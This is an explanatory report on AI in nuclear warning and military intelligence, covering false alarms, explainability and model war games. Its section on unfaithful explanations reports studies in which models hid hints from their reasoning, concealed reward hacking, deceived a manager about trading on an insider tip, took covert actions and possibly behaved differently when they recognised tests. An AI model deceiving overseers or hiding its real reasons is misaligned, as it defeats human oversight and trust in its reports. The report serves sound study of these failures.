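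In other cases, no sensor had detected anything. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario appeared on NORAD's live warning display as a mass Soviet raid. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House official. Gates wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told that 2,200 missiles were coming and was one minute from calling President Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. Elsewhere, the Archive gives the number on the screens as 1,400.

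Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) includes an explanation by the defence secretary, Harold Brown, that officers noticed discrepancies within a minute and rejected the warning in less than six because satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure.

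The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism that day to low tension between the two countries. If so, officers were in effect applying a low base rate. But relations had been worsening for a year. The same display might have persuaded more people during a confrontation.

In May and June 1980, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment put the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Brown to President Carter, lists what the screens showed. On 28 May, Strategic Air Command saw 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while a backup command centre saw 9,000. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200, and later 2,020 land-based ones. The Pentagon's command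 centre saw nothing for 12 minutes, then 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly all landed. Three days later, the screens at three centres showed 2,000, six and 2,020 missiles.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real launch, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the procedures that the alerts had set off took much longer to stop. The conference on 3 June did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, and on 6 June Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 17 minutes. It is also uncertain whether the chip was the cause. Random 2s do not obviously explain a display of six or 9,000 missiles, and Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

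On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a real rocket but misjudged its purpose. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) explains that its altitude and range resembled those of a submarine-launched American Trident missile. It was a research rocket, launched from Norway to study the northern lights, and Norway's advance notice had not reached the radar crew. The rocket flew towards Spitsbergen, away from Russia, and most accounts agree that the Russians understood this within minutes. Petrov's reasoning about small numbers of missiles would not have ruled out an attack here, because Russian officers thought a single missile exploding at high altitude might blind their radars before a larger attack.

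Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares Western and Russian versions of the event. Many retellings describe President Boris Yeltsin with the nuclear briefcase open, deciding whether to launch, and Yeltsin did say that he had used the briefcase. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the scene a day later. He adds that the Russian system is not designed to respond to a single missile and that its standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil.

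People reached the right conclusion every time, usually because evidence that should have accompanied a real attack was missing. This is only partly reassuring, because none of the alarms came at the height of a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, and no real attack has tested whether the same officers would recognise one. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, published by War on the Rocks, points out that an enemy might create such a burst deliberately.

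### What AI can learn from

Warning software can learn from many launches but from no nuclear attacks. Countries test missiles regularly, so engineers can measure how well a system detects launches. According to Wainstein and colleagues, an American over-the-horizon radar system detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches of long-range missiles (94 per cent) in 1966 and 1967. Harmless events are even more common. Forden and colleagues noted in 2000 that Russia had built up more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena that can confuse its satellites.

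In a January 2025 debate described in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that the United States should use AI wherever it can recognise patterns, classify objects or work out flight paths faster than people. Paul Scharre, who led the group that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied that there is no training data for nuclear war and that AI performs badly in situations outside its training. The two were largely describing different tasks. Engineers can check the work Mineiro had in mind against real launches, but they can't do that for software that judges whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war.

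Scharre's claim about novelty fits narrow classifiers better than the general-purpose models of late 2026, which handle many unfamiliar tasks well. But more capable models do not solve the problem of testing. Engineers can use years of data from peacetime to estimate the false-alarm rate in those conditions, but not to estimate performance during a real attack, when explosions, jamming and destroyed sensors could change all the incoming data. Scharre also warned that a good peacetime record could lead people to stop checking. Testing is less of a problem for conventional missile defence, because recent wars have provided data from real attacks.

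Developers can train software on simulated attacks, but it then learns what its designers expect an attack to look like. The test scenario that appeared on NORAD's displays in November 1979 was such a simulation. A model trained on similar scenarios and given only the processed display might well have rated it as a very convincing attack. People caught the error that day by checking the display against satellites and radars, which showed nothing. Software could make the same check if engineers connected it to the raw data.

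### Detecting activity and inferring intent

A correct detection can still leave the purpose of a launch unclear. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the unusual predicted path of one of them led to a threat assessment conference. The missiles were real, but the launches were part of troop training, which better detection could not have revealed.

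The difficulty is greater when the warning concerns ships, aircraft and troops. In May 2024, shortly after the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te, China held an exercise around Taiwan called Joint Sword-2024A, and Taiwan reported substantial air and naval activity. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, uses the exercise to distinguish detecting activity from understanding it. Governments could see what was moving but could not tell whether China meant to send a political signal, coerce Taiwan or prepare for war.

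Bayes' rule shows why more accurate sensors do not close this gap. Suppose that software finds 99 per cent of the warships that leave port. If China would send the same ships to sea for an exercise as for an attack, finding them should not change a government's estimate of the probability of an attack. Only evidence more common before attacks than before exercises should raise it. Large exercises often rehearse the real operation, so there may be little such evidence until late, and a government planning a surprise attack would try to hide it.

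Leaders often act before they can explain an alert, because taking a limited precaution requires less confidence than reaching a conclusion. RSIS warns that such precautions can become part of the crisis. The other side may see a deployment meant to keep options open as preparation for an attack.

### How generated assessments can hide doubt

Language models can turn this kind of uncertain evidence into a fluent account of what an adversary intends, with maps, timelines and percentages. Such an account might mislead a leader even if every fact in it is correct.

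Repetition may make a rare event seem common. If planning software keeps generating crises in which China answers American naval movements with nuclear weapons, planners may come to expect that response and write it into their plans. They would then have raised their estimate of the base rate without observing any real event. This is plausible because people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it. On the other hand, strategists were imagining nuclear wars in detail long before AI, and a model can also generate harmless explanations that a tired staff has overlooked. The scenarios a model generates depend heavily on how the exercise is set up. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* contrasts a 2024 study in which AI players escalated simple war games with 2026 experiments in which they sometimes avoided war until researchers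 changed one of the game's objectives. To establish that repetition shifts planners' estimates, researchers would have to measure those estimates before and after the planners used such a tool.

A label can also make weak evidence about intent look strong. In 2025, Iran answered American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties, and human analysts understood this as restraint. Software that sorts events into categories might have recorded only an act of aggression. The software's response is conjecture, not a test result, and a current language model given the diplomatic background might well have recognised the restraint.

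The percentages are a more serious problem. Nobody can check a 70 per cent chance of nuclear attack the way they can check a 70 per cent chance of rain, by counting how often the forecast event happened, because there are no past attacks to count. The figure may only reflect how closely events match a pattern in the training data, just as the "high confidence" of October 1979 reflected trust in a radar. A more useful display would show how the estimate changes under several assumed base rates, so that a leader could see how much of it came from the evidence and how much from the assumption.

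The third danger is a loop between two countries. One side's software predicts an attack, and its leaders disperse their aircraft as a precaution. The other side sees this and moves its missiles, and the first side's software treats the movement as confirmation. This is an error if the adversary would have moved its missiles in response whether or not it had planned to attack, because the movement is then no evidence of a plan. People can make the same error without software. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures, and a later American intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. The complete loop, with AI on both sides, has so far appeared only in invented scenarios. These show that it is possible, but not how likely it is or how often a telephone call or a sceptical analyst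 would break it.

Eurasia Review describes a simpler failure, which has a precedent in the alarm of November 1979. During an exercise, one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. Along the way, the label "exercise" disappears. The officer at the end has three reports that agree, and would have to trace each one to its origin to discover that the strike was fictional.

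## Can anyone see how the system reached its conclusion?

An officer who traces a briefing back to its origin learns which data went into it, but may still not know how a model got from the data to the conclusion. Reasoning is hidden whenever the person relying on an output cannot see its real basis, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. The table applies four common causes of hidden reasoning to a model that labels a vehicle in a drone image as a missile launcher.

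| Cause | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The computation is hard to interpret | Millions of calculations produce a score, and nobody can read a reason off the numbers | Altering parts of the image to see which ones change the score |
| The stated explanation is unfaithful | The model's text cites the vehicle's shape, but a caption attached to the image settled the answer | Removing the caption and running the model again |
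| Provenance disappears | A briefing mentions "a launcher" but not the single blurred frame behind the claim | A record that links each claim to the original data and lists every later step |
| Secrecy shuts users out | The officer lacks clearance for the image, or has never seen the model's test results | Review by someone with access, or a summary of error rates that users may read |

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what people or software did to it.

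Hidden reasoning matters less when someone can check the conclusion in another way. An analyst can check the claim that a vehicle is a launcher against a newer photograph without knowing anything about the model. No photograph can settle whether a government intends to attack, so an analyst assessing that claim has to rely almost entirely on the system's stated reasons. Hidden reasoning is therefore more dangerous when a system judges intent, including in nuclear warning, than when it identifies objects.

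### What explainability methods show an operator

An image classifier uses millions of learned weights to turn pixel values into a score. Engineers can inspect every weight and still be unable to tell which features of a vehicle affected the score. "Explainable AI" refers to methods that try to produce a readable account of how a system reached its result.

The most familiar kind of explanation is a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most affected the classifier's score. It can be made by covering a small patch, running the classifier again, recording how far the score falls, and repeating this across the whole image. Another method calculates, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. An operator can take some reassurance if the colour is concentrated on a launch tube, but has reason to doubt the result if it falls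 on the surrounding trees.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed how an explanation can expose a faulty classifier in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They deliberately trained a poor classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Their explanation method, LIME, hides random patches of a picture and fits a simple formula to the classifier's resulting scores. When the classifier labelled a husky as a wolf, LIME picked out the snow. Ten of 27 students trusted the classifier before seeing the explanation, and three did afterwards. A launcher classifier could have the same fault if most of its training pictures showed launchers on desert gravel.

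Heat maps suit pictures. For software that works from a list of measurements, engineers often use Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs:

score = average score + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

Suppose a missile detector gives ordinary tracks an average score of 5 per cent and gives one track 85 per cent. The display might attribute 40 of the extra 80 points to speed, 30 to altitude and 10 to brightness. The method calculates these figures by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the score. The division is partly arbitrary when inputs change together, as the speed and altitude of a climbing missile do.

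A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the result. For example, it might show that the system would not have raised an alert if the plume had been 10 per cent dimmer. This may be the most useful kind of explanation for a duty officer, because it shows how close the reading was to the threshold.

All these methods explain the score, and the explanation can be accurate even when the score is wrong. If software had scored NORAD's test scenario of November 1979 as an attack, a Shapley display could have correctly attributed the score to the number of missiles and their flight paths, even though the attack was simulated.

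Some explanations do not describe the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned. Several popular methods still produced much the same heat maps. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture, so they looked sensible whatever the network was doing.

Time also limits the use of explanations in missile warning. DIU's alert tool is meant to show results within five seconds, but an officer needs longer to read and question an explanation. Engineers looking for faults before deployment and investigators after an incident can make fuller use of these methods than a crew on shift. Target analysts usually have more time, although an explanation's accuracy does not determine whether it changes what soldiers do.

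### How researchers test a stated explanation

Language models can explain their outputs in ordinary sentences. These are easier to read than a heat map, but readers can also more easily mistake them for an accurate account of what caused the output. Many models write a chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before an answer. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output.

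The usual test changes one input. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They ask again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the answer switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. The score is a fraction:

faithfulness = explanations that mention the hint / answers that the hint changed

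Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the number of switches to the hinted option needs a correction. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint, 300 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to the two remaining wrong options, 20 to each. Chance would then account for about 20 of the 300 switches, leaving 280. If 70 explanations mention the hint, faithfulness is 70/280, or 25 per cent.

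*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentioned hints that had changed their answers. The six kinds of hint included a supposed expert's opinion, an answer buried in the question's metadata and a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. For the unauthorised-access hint, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for DeepSeek. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reader could not have identified them by looking for short ones.

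In another experiment, Chen, Benton and colleagues trained a model on tasks with a flaw that let it earn points for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases. In five of the six task sets, its chain of thought mentioned the flaw less than 2 per cent of the time.

Critics of such tests point out that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gave models hints that took several steps to decode, and reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the models nearly always wrote those steps out. The chain of thought is thus more informative when a model needs it to complete the task. This is somewhat reassuring for a long calculation about missile tracks, but less so for an assessment that depended on one suggestive sentence in the input, since a model can use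 such a sentence without showing any reasoning.

Researchers can also test a model's chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it, then checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after they break a step, the model was probably not relying on that step. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on the faithfulness of reasoning models, traces this approach to earlier work on Claude models and describes findings that faithfulness depends jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

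Newer models have since replaced those tested in 2025, so the 2025 percentages should not be applied to the models of late 2026. Results varied even within that earlier generation. *Lie to Me* cites a test in which three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models that do not reason at length, though the test used only hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can follow what is driving a model. An explanation may mention the inserted hint but omit another factor that mattered. Monitorability also differs sharply between model families.

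Which text the operator sees also matters. A reasoning model typically writes a long thinking text and then a shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It starts from the hypothesis that the thinking text will mention a misleading hint far more often than the answer does. Work by Xiong and colleagues, cited in *Lie to Me*, suggests that internal traces may be more faithful than visible outputs. A busy command post is likely to display the answer or a summary, so its officers could be reading the less informative part.

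A model's thinking text does not always cause its answer either. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes 2026 experiments on "reasoning theater". Researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to track its answer as it formed. The models settled on an answer early but kept writing as though they were still working it out. An officer reading that text would see evidence being carefully weighed, but the weighing had no effect on the result.

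The same tests would suit an intelligence model. Testers could submit one vehicle image twice, the second time with a note that the commander expects to find launchers nearby. If the note changes the model's answer from "lorry" to "launcher" but the explanation lists only wheels and length, the explanation is unfaithful. The Pentagon has published no results of this kind. Without them, an officer has good reason to stop if an explanation names a doubtful source, but cannot assume the model relied on no such source just because the explanation doesn't name one.

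### Unfaithful explanations and deliberate concealment

A model can misdescribe its own computation without aiming to mislead anyone. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, as children learn at school. It had learned how to add separately from how people describe adding.

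To conceal its reasoning deliberately, a model must have some internal record of the real reason and give a different one because that serves a goal. The evidence that models can do this comes mostly from artificial tests. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), GPT-4 played a stock trader. It received an insider tip and was told that management disapproved of trading on such tips. It often traded on the tip anyway and then gave its manager a different reason. Its notes, which the manager could not see, showed that it had decided to leave the tip out of its explanation.

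*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured how often AI models take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. OpenAI's o3 model did so in 13 per cent of test runs, and training aimed at the problem cut this to 0.4 per cent. Part of the fall may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested, so the rate in real use is less certain.

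Changing an input and checking whether the answer changes can expose both innocent misdescription and concealment, because the method does not rely on the model's own account. The difference between the two faults matters more when an armed force decides what to do next, because innocent misdescription may turn up anywhere, whereas concealment would cluster in the cases a supervisor would object to. Demanding more acceptable explanations can also lead to concealment. Baker and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found that a model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat eventually left the plans out of its text and kept cheating.

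None of this research shows that a military warning or targeting system concealed anything. The best-documented failure of a chatbot in military intelligence looks like an ordinary mistake that people passed on without saying where it came from.

### The Chinese ship

The case became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article described an intelligence report that had circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

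US Special Operations Command Pacific had produced intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

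The analyst then used AI to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that military decision makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable. The format normally implies that a trained person has weighed the sources, but here software had supplied both the central claim and the professional appearance.

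Commanders then began preparing to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's account, in which four sources described the plans. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and another source, said military aircraft were already in the air.

Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had produced it with an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off. This implies that the people preparing to act on the report had not known how it was produced.

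One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The first description fits the other accounts, but the second is one person's judgement. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* overstates the evidence when it describes a near-attack, because the plan was to board the ship. Boarding might or might not have led to shooting or Chinese retaliation. In 1993 American officials accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The confrontation lasted weeks but did not lead to fighting, and inspectors who searched the ship in Saudi Arabia found no such ingredients. The case also shows that intelligence services can misjudge a cargo without AI.

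Much of the 2026 case remains unknown. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the public accounts do not give the ship's name, its destination or the exact date. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* relays that the chatbot may have been a commercial or a government product. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, which would make the difference between the two smaller.

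Nobody has published the analyst's questions or the chatbot's full answer. The answer may have contained a warning that the analyst left out or that the second round of AI writing removed. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot invented the conclusion. But the chatbot could equally have misread an ambiguous item on the manifest, such as industrial equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. It is also unclear who asked for the second look, or why. The system worked, though late, if the procedure required that check, but the outcome depended on luck if one official just happened to be suspicious.

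All these accounts rest on CNN's four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not answer CNN. An official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and remains committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

Interpreting the chatbot's computation would have done little to prevent the error. Someone needed to check the claim about the cargo against the manifest and the intercepts, and to do that they needed a report that showed the claim came from a chatbot's reading of those sources. A faithful chain of thought might have helped the analyst, but it would have helped the commanders only if the report had included it.

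### Keeping a record of the sources

Schuler notes that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI call for systems to be traceable. But officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* adds that, according to one source, AI models have invented information elsewhere in the intelligence community. Some officials also said the technology is pressuring analysts to work faster.

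Labeling every report that AI helped to write would have alerted the commanders in the ship case, but the label will become less informative as AI use spreads. If nearly every analyst uses a language model to correct grammar, nearly every report will carry the label. A useful record would distinguish text that AI only formatted from claims that AI supplied. It would also attach the original document to each claim, so that a reader could open the manifest in a few seconds.

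A model can link to a genuine document that does not support its sentence, so a person or separate software has to read the cited passage and compare the two. For a summary with 50 claims, this could take more time than the model saved. A sensible rule would be to start with the claims that would change a decision. In the ship case, the only such claim was the identity of the cargo.

Secrecy makes such checks harder even when the record is complete. Intelligence agencies often remove details of their sources before sending a report to readers with lower clearances, since a leak could reveal whose communications they intercept. Without those details, a commander may be unable to tell whether the report's conclusion is correct. An agency can protect its sources and still tell the commander how many independent ones it used, how old their information is and whether someone with clearance has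 checked the report's wording against the original.

Armed forces have a good reason not to publish a full list of the weaknesses found in testing, because an adversary who learned that a classifier fails in fog could wait for fog. That is not a reason to withhold the weaknesses from operators, who need to know them more than anyone. It is not publicly known how much operators of systems such as Maven learn about measured error rates. The January 2026 order to field vendors' newest models within 30 days of release adds to the difficulty, because test results for one version may not hold for the next, and the operator's screen can look the same after the change.

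## What if two systems disagree, or agree for the wrong reason?

An officer who cannot see how a system reached its conclusion can ask a second system the same question. If the answers differ, the officer still has to choose. If they match, the officer will probably trust them more, but a match is strong evidence only when the two systems rarely make the same mistake.

### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

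Language models can behave very differently in the same nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. They played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one by each model against itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender, through conventional war, to a nuclear attack on cities. Occasionally the software replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had chosen the original action learned that the change was an accident.

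Nine games had only a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The side with more territory at the deadline won, unless one side had already gained enough to win outright. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Most extreme action it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | Threatening to destroy cities |
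| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | Full nuclear attack |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | Final warning before a full nuclear attack |

Adding a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It reached the level of limited nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Two of its games ended in full nuclear war, both times because an accident pushed a less extreme choice to the top of the scale. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look like the most restrained of the three models, although real crises usually have deadlines.

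The games with deadlines also used different stories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deadlines. In one, Payne told the players that the enemy might launch within hours and that hesitation meant annihilation, so the stakes could account for some of the change. But GPT-5.2 also escalated to nuclear use in a contest over mining rights, where national survival was not at stake, so the deadline probably mattered too.

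Press accounts disagree about the paper's best-known figure, 95 per cent, partly because the paper reports it for two different things. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side did so in every game. Payne also reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The tactical-use category covers a limited nuclear strike and everything higher on the scale, including two actions that are only threats, so it may slightly overstate how often a model fired a weapon. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 per cent, which is close to the average of the three models' separate rates (86, 79 and 64 per cent) rather than the share of games.

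No model ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when it was losing.

### Explanations for the escalation

Two replies in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, dispute what these results mean. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models reveal very little about how human leaders would act. They attribute the models' escalation to the training texts. Strategists have written at length about threats and resolve, but much less about accepting defeat or stopping a nuclear war after the first strike. Governments also exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed. They express their doubts in private meetings, which are missing from the training texts.

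In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that escalation comes from the game instead. The two Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysts simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The AI players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but found a way out of the crisis. League and Dawson then gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

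League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game had different goals from Payne's and no menu of moves. They say they cannot tell which difference mattered. Payne's rules give their suspicion some support because they rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. But the rules cannot be the whole explanation, because all three models played under them and still behaved very differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over alliances, the game ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling.

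League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, changing the goals and the menu separately to separate the causes. The answer would matter for decision support because a planning staff normally gives the software an objective. In that respect, their third version resembles ordinary staff work more than the two peaceful ones do. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would keep such games out of planning and crisis response unless someone has produced an auditable safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Matlin still considers the games a good way to expose faults in AI advisers.

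### Different answers from the same model

A single model may also give conflicting answers. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 invented situations, 76 of which concerned escalation in a crisis. They varied which country was asking and added alarming sentences to some versions. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

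Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option (a threat or actual use) in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, with five matching answers 72 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, at 25 per cent. An officer who asked DeepSeek the same question twice would often have received different advice.

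The answers also varied by model and by the country asking. The share recommending a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7. Averaged over all the models, it was about 10 per cent when the United States was asking and 31 per cent when North Korea was. Some of the variation between countries may be reasonable, since their nuclear doctrines differ. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats, and every model recommended actual use less than 2 per cent of the time. These answers were far more restrained than the play in Payne's games, perhaps because each question stood alone and no model was trying to recover from a losing position.

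Consistent advice is not evidence of good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can show that a model's advice is inconsistent but not which advice is better.

Users can reduce the variation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly repeated the war game from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). All five models in the original game had escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Elbaum and Panter used one small model, Mistral-7B, and changed its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent and made the runs more alike. Telling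 the model to write down ways of de-escalating before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their result also means that whoever writes the instructions can change the advice a great deal with fewer than 50 words, and the officer reading the answer may never see those words.

A prompt's wording can push several models in the same direction. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over Greenland in which all eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more after prompts that primed them for coercion. If a headquarters gave the same loaded instructions to several systems, their answers might agree because of the instructions rather than the evidence.

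### Comparison with human experts

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to people, so it is unclear whether human experts would have been steadier or more cautious. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts with language models, though the models are now old. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played a conventional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. In the scenario, an AI-enabled American weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game.

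GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on nine. The more capable models were no closer to the experts on this measure. The differences pointed towards both restraint and escalation. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. After a conciliatory first move, 65 per cent of the human teams turned aggressive in the second, compared with 73 to 86 per cent of the simulated ones.

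The experts argued with each other, while the simulated team members made short statements and rarely disagreed. Describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the team did. Today's models would probably write a livelier debate, but advisers played by one model can still share its errors, however much they argue.

### Two detectors with a shared blind spot

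Agreement is most persuasive in nuclear warning, where a second alert can make a doubtful reading look like an attack. Suppose two detectors each catch 99 per cent of attacks and raise false alarms on 0.1 per cent of harmless occasions, and that 1 in 100,000 occasions is an attack. By Bayes' rule, an alert from one of them means about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

The value of a second alert depends on how often both detectors raise a false alarm together:

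P(both false) = f² + r × f × (1 − f)

f is each detector's false-alarm rate, and r is the correlation between their errors. When r is 0, the errors are independent, and both detectors raise a false alarm once in a million harmless occasions. When r is 0.5, if one raises a false alarm, the other does so about half the time. When r is 1, they always err together. The table assumes ten million occasions, 100 of them attacks, and that the detectors' misses are as correlated as their false alarms.

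| Correlation of errors | Attacks that both detect | False alarms that both raise | Chance of attack after a joint alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 98 | 110 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 98 | 1,009 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 99 | 5,005 | 2% |
| 1 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second alert raises the chance of attack only from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Even a correlation of 0.01 cuts the chance of attack after two alerts to 47 per cent, from 91 per cent for independent detectors. Testers would need roughly a million harmless readings to tell that correlation from zero, so they could easily mistake correlated detectors for independent ones.

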